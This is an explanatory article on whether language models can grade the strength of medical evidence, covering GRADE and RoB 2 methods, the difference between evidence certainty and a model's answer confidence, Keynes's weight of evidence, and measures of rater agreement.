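# Can language models grade the strength of evidence?

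## Strength of evidence, confidence in an answer, and truth

The strength of evidence for a claim is how far the available studies justify believing it. Medicine has the most explicit methods for judging it, since doctors have to choose treatments whether or not anyone has studied them well. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now answer medical questions and summarise research for doctors and patients. Readers want to know both what the studies found and how much to trust the findings. A confident answer may reflect only the model's confidence that it has reported a finding correctly, even when that finding comes from two small trials. So it matters whether models can report the strength of evidence for a claim separately from their confidence in their own answers.

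### Studies and estimates

In a randomised trial, researchers assign people to a treatment or to a comparison by chance, so that the groups should differ at the start only by luck. In an observational study nobody assigns anything. Researchers compare people who happened to get the treatment with people who did not, and the two groups may differ in age, wealth or health in ways that themselves change the outcome. A systematic review finds, appraises and combines all the research on one question by a stated method. Reviewers often combine the results in a meta-analysis, a weighted average in which the more precise studies usually count for more. That average is the pooled estimate. Around it they put a confidence interval, a range that shows how far chance alone could have moved the result. (Strictly: if one repeated the whole exercise many times, about 95% of the 95% intervals would contain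 the true value, provided the studies had no other faults.)

*Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a meta-analysis of randomised trials in patients who caught pneumonia outside hospital. The meta-analysis found that corticosteroids, a class of anti-inflammatory drugs, led to 29 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients, with a confidence interval from 52 fewer to 6 fewer. Every value in the interval means fewer deaths, but the interval accounts only for chance. If the trials had lost track of their sickest patients, or if journals had published only the favourable trials, the true effect could easily lie outside the interval, and the calculation would not show it.

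### Five things that come apart

Someone who asks "How sure are we that corticosteroids reduce deaths from this kind of pneumonia?" could mean several things.

- Truth: the drugs reduce deaths or they do not, whatever anyone thinks and whatever the trials found.
- Probability: how likely the claim is, given everything a person knows, including physiology, experience with similar drugs and suspicions about who ran the trials.
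- Certainty of evidence: how sure one may be, given the available studies, that the true effect lies in a stated range or on one side of a stated threshold. GRADE, the most widely used rating method, has four levels for this: high, moderate, low and very low.
- Answer confidence: the probability a model gives, in words or numbers, that its own answer is correct.
- Strength of recommendation: how firmly a guideline advises doctors to give the drugs, which depends on values, harms and costs as well as on evidence.

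GRADE's developers first called certainty of evidence "quality of evidence", then "confidence in the estimates", and for years they defined it as confidence that the estimate of an effect is correct. *The GRADE Working Group clarifies the construct of certainty of evidence* (Hultcrantz, Rind and colleagues, 2017) replaced that definition because people choosing a treatment don't need the estimate to be exactly right. It gives the example of an imaginary drug that prevents strokes. The pooled estimate is a reduction of 1.3 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 0.6 to 2.0. If the drug is cheap and nearly harmless, a panel might recommend it for any reduction above 0.5 points. The whole interval is above that threshold, so certainty is high, assuming the trials have no other serious faults. Now suppose the drug also gives an extra 0.5% of patients a heart attack. The panel will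 want a reduction of at least 1 point, and the interval extends below that, so certainty that the effect is big enough falls to moderate even though the studies are the same. A grade is therefore incomplete without a threshold, which matters when comparing a model's grade with a panel's.

Certainty that an effect exceeds 0.5 points is close to being a probability, but it differs from the probability in the list above in what information it may draw on. Andrews, Schünemann and colleagues (2013) note in *GRADE guidelines* that only low quality evidence supports giving plasma or vitamin K to limit bleeding inside the skull in a patient on the blood thinner warfarin. A doctor who understands clotting may still think it very likely that the treatment helps. This does not contradict the grade, because the doctor's probability draws on physiology and the grade describes the studies.

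### Trying the distinctions on cases

Answer confidence is probably the easiest of the five to mistake for certainty of evidence, since a model can express both in similar words. Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis is a scarring of the lungs with no known cause, and according to Andrews and colleagues, the evidence that steroids help these patients warrants only low confidence. A model asked how good that evidence is might answer "poor" and give a 97% probability that its answer is right. That 97% is appropriate, but it would do harm if a patient saw "97% sure" next to the word "steroids".

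Many high quality randomised trials support inhaled steroids for asthma. A small model trained on little medical text might have learned this only partly and give its answer a probability of 60%, while a larger model gives it 99%, even though the strength of the evidence is the same for both.

Researchers judge a model's confidence in its answers partly by calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the answers are right. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives a probability of 80% are right. Researchers also look at discrimination, the ability to rank true or better-supported items above others. The usual measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly picked right answer has a higher score than a randomly picked wrong one. Ties count as half, so guessing gets 50%. A model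 can do well on one measure and badly on the other. A model that gets 70% of questions right and states 70% every time has perfect calibration but an AUROC of 50%. One that states 52% for every right answer and 51% for every wrong one has an AUROC of 100% but terrible calibration.

Tayebi Arasteh (2026), in *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, summarizes earlier work as finding that the certainty language models express is poorly calibrated and often a bad guide to which of their answers are right. Better calibration would help readers in other ways, but it would not show them how strong the evidence is. A perfectly calibrated model could still put 97% on "the evidence is poor" for lung scarring and 99% on "the evidence is good" for asthma, so the two numbers would be nearly the same even though the evidence differs in strength.

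A later trial that overturns an accepted practice can show that a well-supported claim was false. Tayebi Arasteh uses a catalogue of 395 such reversals and labels nearly all of them as false claims that once had high-grade support. It is somewhat doubtful that they all had such support, because doctors adopt practices for many reasons and a standard practice may not have been well tested. Hormone replacement therapy after menopause is an example. In the 1990s, observational studies suggested that it substantially lowered the risk of heart disease, and many family doctors urged it on their patients. Randomised trials later proved the benefit false, at least in women well past menopause. But as Andrews and colleagues point out, the evidence had warranted only low confidence. Panels had based recommendations that were strong, or that readers took for strong, on studies too weak to support them.

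A claim can rest on several good trials, deserve a high grade, and still be overturned by a larger trial. This must sometimes happen unless "high" means "certain". If true effects lay where high-grade evidence put them 95 times in 100, one in twenty such claims would still be wrong, even though the people who graded them had made no mistake.

The strength of a recommendation can also differ from the strength of the evidence, and sometimes should. Blastomycosis is a fungal infection that can kill when it spreads through the body. High quality evidence indicates that the drug amphotericin is more toxic than itraconazole, but only low quality evidence indicates that it saves more lives. Andrews and colleagues reason that nearly every patient in real danger of death would take the more toxic drug for the chance that it works, so a panel may strongly recommend it. One panel similarly made a strong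 recommendation for the antiviral oseltamivir in patients hospitalized with H5N1 bird flu, on evidence it rated as very low quality. In both cases, a panel would have little to regret if later evidence proved it wrong.

Under the current GRADE rule, set out by Guyatt (2025) in *Core GRADE 7*, strong recommendations need high or moderate certainty evidence in all but special circumstances. Panels do not always follow this rule. Yao, Guyatt and Djulbegovic, in *Can we trust strong recommendations based on low quality evidence?*, describe a tendency to issue strong recommendations on low quality evidence, often with harmful results. Strong evidence can also lead to a weak recommendation. After a kidney transplant, the drug tacrolimus keeps more grafts alive than cyclosporine does but causes more diabetes, and even perfect evidence on both points would leave many patients with a hard choice.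 It is therefore an error for a model to read "strongly recommended" in a guideline and report "strong evidence", although the similar wording makes the mistake easy to make.

### Keynes and the untested coin

Asking a model for a single probability instead would leave something out, as an old argument in the philosophy of probability shows.

Suppose someone has tossed a coin 10,000 times and seen 5,000 heads. A second coin may be bent, in either direction, and nobody has tossed it. The probability of heads on the next toss is one half for both. Hill (2019) describes the same situation with two urns of black and white balls. An observer has seen two draws from the first urn, one of them black, and a million draws from the second, half of them black. Standard Bayesian theory, which represents belief by precise probabilities, allows a degree of belief of one half in black for each urn, even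 though the observer has far more evidence about the second.

The economist John Maynard Keynes called this second quantity "weight". New relevant evidence may raise or lower the probability of a conclusion, but it always adds weight because it increases the total amount of evidence. Put loosely, probability depends on the difference between the evidence for and the evidence against, and weight depends on their sum. (The statistician I. J. Good later used "weight of evidence" to mean how far a result shifts the odds.) Keynes doubted that weight had much practical significance, and it has none for a single bet on the next toss.

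The amount of evidence behind a probability matters when more evidence may come. Suppose one coin has landed heads in 5,000 of 10,000 tosses and another has never been tossed. If every possible bias was equally likely before any tosses, the probability of another head after h heads in n tosses is (h + 1)/(n + 2), which is 50% for both coins. If each coin then lands heads ten times in a row, the probability rises to 5,011/10,012, or 50.05%, for the tested coin and to 11/12, or about 92%, for the other. Someone deciding whether to pay for another trial of a drug needs to know how much new results could change the current estimate.

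The amount of evidence doesn't show whether it favours one hypothesis over another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) calls this the balance of evidence, as distinct from its weight, and notes that evidence can be balanced because there is too little of it or because different pieces conflict. A probability of one half that a drug works might come from no trials or from ten large trials that contradict each other, and a researcher would respond to these cases quite differently.

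### What a distribution can carry, and what a grade adds

A Bayesian can distinguish the two coins by reporting a probability distribution over each coin's bias, rather than only the probability of heads on the next toss. For the tested coin, nearly all the probability lies between 49% and 51% heads, while for the untested coin it is spread evenly from 0% to 100%. Both distributions average 50%, but the tested coin's is narrower because there is more evidence about its bias.

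The reply also applies to medicine, where the distribution covers the size of an effect. The stroke drug had an estimated reduction of 1.3 points, with an interval from 0.6 to 2.0. If one starts with no opinion and treats the uncertainty as a normal curve, its standard deviation is 0.7/1.96, or about 0.36 points. The probability that the true reduction exceeds 0.5 points is then about 99%, and the probability that it exceeds 1 point is about 80%. The same distribution gives a probability for every threshold, whereas GRADE requires a new rating for each.

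The width of a distribution doesn't exactly measure the weight of evidence. If two small trials happen to agree closely and a larger, better one contradicts them, the distribution should get wider even though the amount of evidence has grown. Keynes gave a numerical example of this. Certainty of evidence also differs from Keynes's weight, because an extra study always adds weight but can lower certainty, and should lower it when good studies conflict.

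The harder problem is choosing the distribution. The calculation for the stroke drug assumed that chance was the only source of error. If trials were biased or missing, the believable range would be wider than the confidence interval, or shifted, and Hultcrantz and colleagues concede that its exact distribution would be hard to determine. If a reviewer suspects bias in the stroke trials and allows for it with an extra standard deviation of half a point, the probability of a reduction above 0.5 points falls from 99% to about 90%. With a whole point, it falls to 77%. The reviewer can't tell from the trial reports which allowance is right.

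Some philosophers respond by representing belief with a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an urn of ninety marbles, of which thirty are red and the rest are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow", though some experiments have found this pattern to be less common than its fame suggests. The first choice implies that red is more probable than blue and the second that blue is more probable than red, so no single distribution fits both. With a set of distributions, the probability of blue can range from 0 to 2/3 while that of red stays at 1/3. *Imprecise probability and the measurement of Keynes's 'Weight of arguments'* (Peden, 2018) applies this approach to measuring weight.

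GRADE's four levels look crude next to these tools, and they do lose information. The steps between levels have no fixed size, so averaging grades makes little sense. A rating of "moderate" gives no probability, so nobody can use it to work out an expected benefit or check its calibration directly. But grades let reviewers record a fault that they cannot honestly quantify. If reviewers judge that the trials have a serious risk of bias, they lower the rating by a level and write down why, and a reader who disagrees can see exactly which judgement to dispute. Publishing a distribution with the same notes would be better where someone can defend the numbers, but usually nobody can.

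### What a model would have to do

When a model grades the certainty of evidence, its grade should change if the studies change, but not if only its familiarity with the answer changes. Experiments can test both requirements. A tester could ask a model to grade a summary of eight large, well-run asthma trials, then replace them with two small trials whose confidence interval crosses the threshold, keeping the drug, disease and writing style the same. The grade should fall by about as much as a competent panel would lower it. The tester could then restore the eight trials and give the drug an invented code name. The model may become less sure of many things, but it should give the eight trials the same grade as before.

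The test needs both halves, because a model that answers "moderate" to everything would pass the half where the grade should stay the same, and a model whose grade changes with any edit would pass the half where the studies change. As a further check, the model can be told that a later trial overturned the treatment and asked how good the evidence was before that trial, which should not change its grade.

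Grading is less straightforward when the model gets only a claim and has to recall the studies itself. Well-known treatments tend to have more trials behind them, so a model that relied on familiarity would often be right. It would have been badly wrong about hormone therapy in the 1990s, which doctors knew well but no good trial supported. Tayebi Arasteh gave 22 models claims without the studies, and the models' stated grades matched the reference grades no better than chance. A model that cannot recall the studies should say it does not know the grade, rather than answer "very low", which is a claim about studies that may be excellent.

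## How GRADE and RoB 2 turn studies into a rating

Reviewers usually grade evidence by first checking each study for flaws that could have biased its result, then judging how much all the studies together can support. The standard tool for a single randomised trial is RoB 2, published in 2019 for Cochrane, an international organisation that produces systematic reviews of health care. The standard tool for a body of evidence is GRADE. Both methods mix fixed rules with personal judgement, and anyone testing a model on them needs to know which parts are which, because breaking a rule is an error but weighing harms differently may not be.

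### Judging one trial with RoB 2

An assessor using RoB 2 judges one numerical result, such as the difference in pain after three months, and not the trial as a whole. A trial can count deaths accurately and measure pain badly. Sterne, Savović and colleagues (2019), in *RoB 2*, define bias as a systematic departure from the effect that a large randomised trial without any flaws would find. The assessor has to consider five domains and may not add others:

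- Randomisation: whether anyone could have steered particular patients into one group.
- Deviations from the intended interventions: whether patients got something other than the treatment in the protocol, for example because their doctors knew which group they were in.
- Missing outcome data: whether the patients with no recorded result probably did better or worse than the rest.
- Measurement of the outcome: whether knowing who got the treatment could have influenced the measurements.
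- Selection of the reported result: whether the researchers picked the published figure from several time points, scales or analyses because of how it came out.

Within each domain, the assessor answers signalling questions, which are meant to be reasonably factual, with "yes", "probably yes", "probably no", "no" or "no information". "Yes" and "probably yes" have the same consequences, and "probably" only records that the assessor had to infer the answer. The full guidance, *Revised Cochrane risk-of-bias tool for randomized trials (RoB 2)* (Higgins, Savović and colleagues, 2019), gives the example of a large trial run by an experienced trials unit. The trial's report, published in a journal with strict word limits, doesn't say how the unit generated the random sequence. The assessor should normally answer "probably yes" when asked whether the sequence was random.

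The randomisation domain has three questions. Was the sequence random? Was the next assignment hidden from the staff who enrolled patients? Do differences between the groups at the start suggest a problem with the randomisation? If staff could see the next assignment, the proposed rating is "high risk" whatever the other answers are. If they could not, and the groups look alike, it is "low risk" even when the report has no information about the sequence. If the report has no information about whether the assignments were hidden, the proposed rating is "some concerns" when the groups look alike and "high risk" when they don't.

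Higgins and colleagues describe a 1948 trial in which patients with heart attacks got anticoagulants if they arrived on an odd date and conventional treatment if they arrived on an even date, so anyone could predict what the next patient would get. The trial enrolled 589 patients on odd dates and 442 on even dates, which suggests that somebody was steering patients towards anticoagulants. The trial does badly on all three questions, but the predictable assignments alone would be enough for a rating of "high risk".

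An answer of "no information" is a reason for concern when the question is about something any decent report would include, such as how many patients dropped out. It does not count against a trial when the question is about signs of a problem, because it then means that the report shows none.

A hypothetical trial shows how the domains combine. A central service assigns 300 people with schizophrenia to a new drug or a placebo. The groups look alike, neither patients nor staff know who is getting the drug, and the researchers report the symptom score they had planned to report. But a quarter of the patients drop out. Four domains come out as low risk. For missing data, the assessor answers up to four questions in turn:

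1. Does the trial have data for all, or nearly all, of the patients? No.
2. Is there evidence that the missing data did not bias the result? No.
3. Could dropping out depend on the score a patient would have had? Yes.
4. Is it likely that it did? Probably yes, since the guidance notes that in schizophrenia trials continuing symptoms make people more likely to leave.

The rules then give a proposed rating of "high risk". If an assessor thinks the analysis accounted for the characteristics that made patients leave, they can answer "probably no" to the last question, which changes the proposed rating to "some concerns".

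The overall judgement generally follows the worst domain, so the symptom result is at high risk even though the other four domains are at low risk. A result is at low risk overall only if all five domains are. "Some concerns" in one domain means "some concerns" overall, but assessors may raise this to "high risk" if concerns in several domains together substantially lower confidence in the result. The guidance sets no minimum number of domains for this. If the same trial had also counted deaths from a complete national register, the result for deaths could be at low risk.

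Assessors may override any proposed judgement if they write down why. Higgins and colleagues describe some cases where this is likely. If the groups differ a lot at the start even though the methods look sound, the rules propose "some concerns", but an assessor who investigates may settle on "low" or "high". Hiding the assignments matters less when all the patients have a similar prognosis, or when nobody involved has strong beliefs about which treatment is better.

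Assessors must also decide beforehand which effect they care about. The START trial compared immediate with deferred drug treatment for HIV, and 30% of the people assigned to wait started treatment earlier than the protocol specified. Those early starts are a serious problem for estimating the effect of actually waiting, but much less of a problem for estimating the effect of telling people to wait.

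### RoB 1 and ROBINS-I

Cochrane's older tool, RoB 1, dates from 2008. Assessors judged each domain directly, without signalling questions or rules to propose an answer, and could choose "unclear". Sterne and colleagues report that assessors often chose "unclear", rated few trials as low risk, and were confused about whether every unblinded trial (one in which people know who is getting which treatment) counts as high risk. RoB 2 has no "unclear". Its middle category, "some concerns", describes a level of risk rather than the assessor's uncertainty. Its developers expected more results to be rated as low risk, especially in unblinded trials. The two tools can therefore give the same trial different labels even when both are applied correctly, so a researcher who scores a model's RoB 2 judgements against published RoB 1 judgements will count some good answers as errors.

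The extra structure has drawbacks. In *Core GRADE 4*, Guyatt, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe RoB 2 as complex and hard to apply, and cite studies in which its users often disagreed. They consider a newer tool, ROBUST-RCT, a closer fit with their own approach. It has six core items, and for each one the assessor first records whether the researchers took a precaution and then judges whether its absence matters. For example, failing to blind the participants doesn't matter if they are newborn babies.

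Many reviewers use ROBINS-I to assess non-randomised studies of treatments. The main concern in these studies is confounding, which occurs when treated and untreated people differ in ways that affect the outcome. Assessors list the likely confounders before they start. In the current version, they then answer three to eleven signalling questions in each of seven domains and rate each domain's risk of bias as low, moderate, serious or critical.

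According to Cochrane's *Version 2 of the ROBINS-I tool to assess risk of bias* (2025), the new version adds rules that propose judgements, which the 2016 version lacked. It also covers "immortal time". Suppose a study counts people as treated only if they collected a second prescription. Nobody in the treated group can have died before collecting it, so even a useless drug will seem to protect them. The tool's development group expects to refine it further in response to user feedback.

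### Rating a body of evidence with GRADE

More than 110 organisations, including the World Health Organization, have adopted GRADE, according to *Assessing the certainty of the evidence in systematic reviews* (Brignardello-Petersen and Guyatt, 2024). The GRADE guidance grew over twenty years into a large and partly outdated set of papers. *Why Core GRADE is needed* (Guyatt, 2025) introduces a seven-part BMJ series that restates the essentials under the name Core GRADE.

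Reviewers rate each outcome separately, and they must define the question first, because the rating depends on it. Brignardello-Petersen and Guyatt illustrate this with six observational studies of breakfast cereal and death. If the question is whether eating cereal makes people live longer, trials would be the right design, so the studies start at "low". If the question is only whether cereal eaters live longer, observational studies are the right design, so they start at "high". In both cases, the rating drops one level because the results conflict, which leaves very low certainty for the first question and moderate certainty for the second.

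In Core GRADE, which covers the effects of treatments, randomised trials start at high certainty and non-randomised studies at low. However, non-randomised studies can provide high certainty about harms that rarely happen to untreated people. Guyatt and colleagues describe a study of more than 97,000 people who had a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. Of every 1,000 people, 1.64 had bleeding serious enough to need hospital care and 0.85 had a perforated bowel. Because these harms rarely happen to anyone else within a given month, the study can provide high certainty without a control group.

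From the starting level, reviewers may rate down for five reasons.

To rate risk of bias, reviewers start from their judgements of the individual studies. Core GRADE classes each study as either low or high risk, so reviewers must decide where to put studies that RoB 2 rates "some concerns". They must also decide how many faults make a study high risk. Guyatt and colleagues cite three reviews that set the limit at one, two and three faulty items respectively. Guyatt and colleagues consider one or two reasonable and more than that questionable, but admit that nobody knows how often a risk of bias leads to actual bias, and that nobody is likely to find out.

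What reviewers do next depends on how much weight the high-risk studies carry in the pooled estimate. If those studies dominate, reviewers pool everything and usually rate down. The suggested cut-off is more than 65% of the weight or, more strictly, at least 55%. If low-risk studies carry a fair share of the weight, reviewers compare the results of the two groups. They keep all the studies if the results agree, because the faults then seem to have had little effect on the results, and use only the low-risk studies if the results clearly disagree. They do not rate down in either case. In a review of corticosteroids for pneumonia, reviewers used the low-risk trials' estimate that the drugs shortened the hospital stay by 1 day, rather than the high-risk trials' estimate of 4.4 days.

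Reviewers also consider which way a bias would push the results. Some unblinded trials added the drug primaquine to malaria treatment and found no increase in side effects. Doctors who know that a patient is taking an extra drug tend to blame it for symptoms, so the lack of blinding should have made primaquine look more harmful than it is, and the reviewers were right not to rate down the evidence.

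Inconsistency means unexplained differences between the results of the studies. Reviewers look at how far apart the estimates are, how much their confidence intervals overlap, and whether they fall on the same side of the threshold. The I² statistic gives the percentage of the variation that chance does not explain, but it can mislead. *Core GRADE 3* (Guyatt, Schandelmaier and colleagues, 2025) discusses 13 trials of injecting painkillers around the knee after knee replacement, with an I² of about 95%. Patients had less pain with the injections in 12 of the trials, so there is no serious inconsistency about whether the injections help at all. But if patients would only care about a reduction of at least 10 points on a 100-point scale, reviewers should rate down, because eight trials reach that and five do not. When a difference between groups of patients convincingly explains the conflict,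 reviewers rate each group separately. They should be sceptical of such explanations, particularly ones that nobody proposed in advance.

Indirectness is a mismatch between the studies and the question. *Core GRADE 5* (Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of antibody drugs for covid-19. Trials in 2020 and 2021 showed that the drugs saved lives. Then the omicron variant took over, and the antibodies worked far less well against it in the laboratory. The trials were still sound, but they had become very indirect evidence about current patients. Milder mismatches often don't justify rating down, because relative effects seldom differ much between, say, older and younger patients. Surrogate outcomes are more worrying, because a drug that improves a blood test may not help the patient.

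Reviewers rate down for imprecision if the confidence interval crosses the threshold, and usually by two levels if it includes both an important benefit and an important harm. Guyatt and colleagues describe a comparison of lower and standard steroid doses for vasculitis, an inflammation of the blood vessels. The estimate was 21 fewer deaths per 1,000 with the lower dose, but the interval ran from 60 fewer to 36 more, so certainty of an important benefit can be no better than low. Reviewers also check the number of patients if a treatment seems to cut a risk by more than 30% or 40%. They rate down if the trials together enrolled fewer patients than one properly planned trial would need, because later trials often fail to confirm early reports of huge effects.

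Publication bias can arise when researchers and companies don't publish disappointing results. Guyatt and colleagues cite 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration. The agency considered 38 of them positive, and 37 of those appeared in journals. It considered the other 36 negative or questionable. Of those, 22 were never published and 11 were published as if they were positive. Reviewers seldom have such records. They can plot the results of small studies against those of large ones and look for a gap where small negative studies should be, but this needs about ten studies, and a gap may have other causes. A set of small trials all paid for by industry is enough reason to suspect publication bias.

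Reviewers can also rate non-randomised studies up. They may add one level if the treatment at least doubles or halves the risk, and two if it changes the risk more than fivefold, because unmeasured differences between people can rarely explain such large effects. Infants who slept on their fronts had 4.46 times the odds of sudden death of those who slept on their backs (95% interval 2.98 to 6.68), which is enough to add one level. Reviewers can also rate up if higher doses have larger effects, but this sign is less reliable. Several studies found more pancreatic cancer the more coffee people drank, but the cause was smoking, and heavy smokers drank more coffee. Older GRADE guidance also allows rating up when studies find an effect that the remaining confounding should have hidden.

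Reviewers use a set phrase for each final level of certainty. They write that a treatment "improves" the outcome when certainty is high, "likely improves" it when certainty is moderate, and "may improve" it when certainty is low. When certainty is very low, they write that they are very uncertain.

### A worked rating

Suppose several randomised trials compare a drug with a placebo for preventing heart attacks. The trials are all at low risk of bias, agree with one another and fit the question, and there is no sign of missing studies. Without the drug, 100 in 1,000 patients have a heart attack. The pooled risk ratio, the risk with the drug divided by the risk without it, is 0.80, with a 95% interval from 0.66 to 0.97. With the drug, 100 × 0.80 = 80 patients in 1,000 have a heart attack, which is 20 fewer. The interval runs from 34 fewer to 3 fewer.

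If reviewers are asking whether the drug prevents any heart attacks, the threshold is zero and certainty is high, because the whole interval is on the side of benefit. If they are asking whether it prevents at least 10 per 1,000, certainty drops to moderate, because the estimate of 20 is beyond the threshold but the interval extends down to 3. They would take off two levels if the interval also included an important harm, or if they thought "may" described the result better than "likely".

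With a threshold of 25, the estimate is too small to count as important, so reviewers rate how sure they are that the effect is unimportant. The interval extends above the threshold, to 34, so this certainty is also moderate. The same trials can therefore support either "likely has an important benefit" or "likely has little to no benefit", depending on how large a benefit patients would consider worthwhile.

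The baseline risk matters just as much. If the risk ratio also holds for sicker patients, of whom 400 in 1,000 would have a heart attack without the drug, the drug prevents 80 heart attacks per 1,000 patients (12 to 136), and there is high certainty that it prevents at least 10. For healthier patients with a baseline risk of 20 in 1,000, it prevents 4 (about 1 to 7), and there is high certainty that it prevents fewer than 10.

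Trials at high risk of bias change the ratings in ways that are not always obvious. The table again uses a baseline risk of 100 per 1,000 and weights each pooled trial by its precision. "Sound" and "flawed" mean low and high risk of bias.

| Trials | Fewer heart attacks per 1,000 | Certainty of any benefit | Certainty of at least 10 prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound trials only | 20 (34 to 3) | High | Moderate |
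| The same result, but mostly from flawed trials | 20 (34 to 3) | Moderate | Low |
| Sound trials, plus flawed ones with 40% of the weight and the same risk ratio | 20 (31 to 7) | High | Moderate |
| Sound trials, plus flawed ones with 40% of the weight and a risk ratio of 0.50 | 20 (34 to 3), from the sound trials only | High | Moderate |
| Sound trials, plus flawed ones with 70% of the weight and the same risk ratio | 20 (28 to 11) | Moderate | Moderate |

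If the flawed trials have a risk ratio of 0.50, pooling all the trials would give 34 fewer heart attacks (43 to 23), which would look like excellent evidence of an important benefit. Using only the sound trials avoids this mistake.

In the last row, the added flawed trials agree exactly with the sound ones and narrow the interval, yet certainty of any benefit falls from high to moderate. Reviewers who had never found the flawed trials would have given a higher grade. The grade falls because the rule depends on how much of the weight comes from flawed trials, not on whether the sound trials would be enough by themselves. Guyatt and colleagues tell reviewers to rate down "in most instances" when flawed studies dominate, so a panel could depart from the rule here, and probably should.

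### Arithmetic, reading, judgement and values

The steps of both methods differ in what they require.

| Step | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Pooling results, applying a risk ratio to a baseline risk, checking whether an interval crosses a threshold | Arithmetic |
| Going from signalling answers to RoB 2's proposed judgement | Following a fixed rule |
| Finding out how a trial assigned patients, how many dropped out and who measured the outcome | Reading |
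| Looking for registered trials without published results | Reading |
| Choosing a baseline risk | Reading, then judgement about which patients it fits |
| Answering "probably", overriding a proposal, deciding how many faults make a trial high risk | Judgement |
| Deciding whether differences between trials or patients matter, and whether to take off one level or two | Judgement |
| Choosing the smallest effect worth having | Value choice |

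A model makes an error if it treats the interval from 34 to 3 as not crossing 10, or if it misses that a quarter of the patients dropped out. But if the model uses a threshold of 3 and a panel uses 10, their grades will differ, and nothing in the trial reports can show which is right. A fair test would therefore either give the model the panel's threshold or require it to state its own.

Even the choice of what to rate can depend on the results. If reviewers plan to rate their certainty that a treatment has some effect but get an estimate close to zero, Zeng, Hultcrantz and colleagues, in *Rating certainty when the target threshold is the null*, advise them to rate their certainty that it has little or no effect instead. Their example is a review of seven trials with 9,595 patients, which compared lower with standard blood pressure targets and estimated no difference in deaths, with an interval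 from 10 fewer to 10 more per 1,000. If a difference of 5 deaths per 1,000 would matter, the interval includes both an important benefit and an important harm, so reviewers may lower the rating by one or two levels. When it is unclear whether an estimate is big enough to matter, Zeng and colleagues think reviewers can reasonably switch or not, as long as they explain why.

### Objections to GRADE

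A common complaint is that four levels are too few. In the heart attack example, two claims with very different probabilities get the same rating. If chance is the only source of error and one starts with no opinion, the probability that the drug prevents at least 4 heart attacks per 1,000 is about 97%, and the probability that it prevents at least 19 is about 55%. The interval crosses both thresholds, so the basic rule gives moderate certainty for both. But raising the threshold from 3 to 4 lowers the rating by a whole level, even though the probability falls by less than one percentage point.

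GRADE's defenders can reasonably reply that reviewers may rate down twice when "likely" would be too strong, which could separate the 97% from the 55%. Reviewers also publish the estimate and its interval next to the grade. The percentages above, like those for the stroke drug earlier, leave out bias. Guyatt and colleagues considered adding separate thresholds for moderate and large effects, but report that users struggled with them and gained little. The reply works best for readers who look at the interval, since someone who hears only "moderate certainty", perhaps from a chatbot, gets none of this extra information.

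Another objection is that different people will not reach the same grade. This is plausible because the procedure leaves many cut-offs open, such as whether one, two or perhaps three faults make a trial high-risk, whether the threshold is 55% or 65% of the weight, and whether a wide interval lowers the grade by one level or two. The next section covers how often raters disagree. Guyatt and colleagues do not claim that there is one correct cut-off, but they ask reviewers to state which one they chose and why. This makes disagreements easier to trace but does not reduce their number, and it is little help to a doctor who has two reviews with different grades and no time to redo either.

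The most serious objection is that the grades may not predict well which estimates will hold up. Estimates with high grades should usually survive new research, and those with low grades should change more often. Gartlehner and colleagues tested this in a 2016 study, *The predictive validity of quality of evidence grades for the stability of effect estimates was low*. They took questions that Cochrane reviews had eventually answered with high quality evidence and prepared 160 documents presenting evidence of varying quality. Professional reviewers graded the documents without relying on the final answer, and the researchers checked whether each estimate agreed with the high quality one.

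The grades were only slightly better than guessing at predicting which estimates would hold up, scoring between 0.56 and 0.58 on a statistic equivalent to AUROC, where 0.5 is chance. Estimates with high grades held up less often than people who produce and use such grades had expected, and those with low grades held up more often.

This doesn't necessarily refute GRADE. The reviewers used a version adapted for American review centres, and they worked before the 2017 redefinition of certainty in terms of thresholds and ranges. Under the newer definition, a rating of certainty that a treatment prevents at least 10 deaths is still right even if the estimate later halves from 30 deaths prevented to 15. The choice of questions may also have made low-graded evidence look more reliable than it usually is. Researchers tend to keep studying treatments that look promising, so weak early evidence may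 be better than usual on questions that later got strong evidence.

Still, the result is disappointing for a method that so many organisations use. These excuses could explain why the discrimination was below, say, 0.8, but it is harder to believe that they explain nearly all of the gap between 0.8 and 0.57. A fairer test of current GRADE would record the threshold along with each grade, wait for large new trials, and count how often the effect fell on the predicted side of the threshold. The same test would work for grades from a model, and it would not require treating the human grades as correct.

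## How far human raters agree with one another

Two careful people who apply GRADE or RoB 2 to the same evidence often reach different ratings. Estimates of how often this happens vary widely. Some researchers call GRADE reproducible, while others find agreement little better than chance. Part of this variation comes from differences in the raters and the evidence, and the rest comes from the choice of agreement statistic, because different statistics can give very different results for the same ratings.

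### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of items that two raters label the same way. But it also counts agreement that happens by luck. If two raters each call 90% of trials "low risk" at random, they will still agree about 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1).

Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

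Chance agreement is how often raters would agree if they picked labels at random, with each rater using each label as often as they actually did. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance, and a negative value means less than chance. Fleiss' kappa applies the same idea to three or more raters. Many researchers describe the result in terms that Landis and Koch proposed in 1977, though the cut-offs are only conventions: "slight" up to 0.20, "fair" up to 0.40, "moderate" up to 0.60, "substantial" up to 0.80 and "almost perfect" above that.

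Plain kappa counts a disagreement between "high" and "moderate" as heavily as one between "high" and "very low". Weighted kappa counts smaller disagreements less. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the average distance between the two raters' grades to the average distance expected by chance. The distance is either the number of levels between the grades (linear weights) or the square of that number (quadratic weights).

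Suppose two raters grade 100 bodies of evidence, each uses all four GRADE levels 25 times, and they agree on 60. Unweighted κ is 0.47 no matter how far apart their grades are on the other 40. If all 40 are one level apart, linear weights give 0.68 and quadratic weights give 0.84. If all 40 are two levels apart, both weightings give 0.36.

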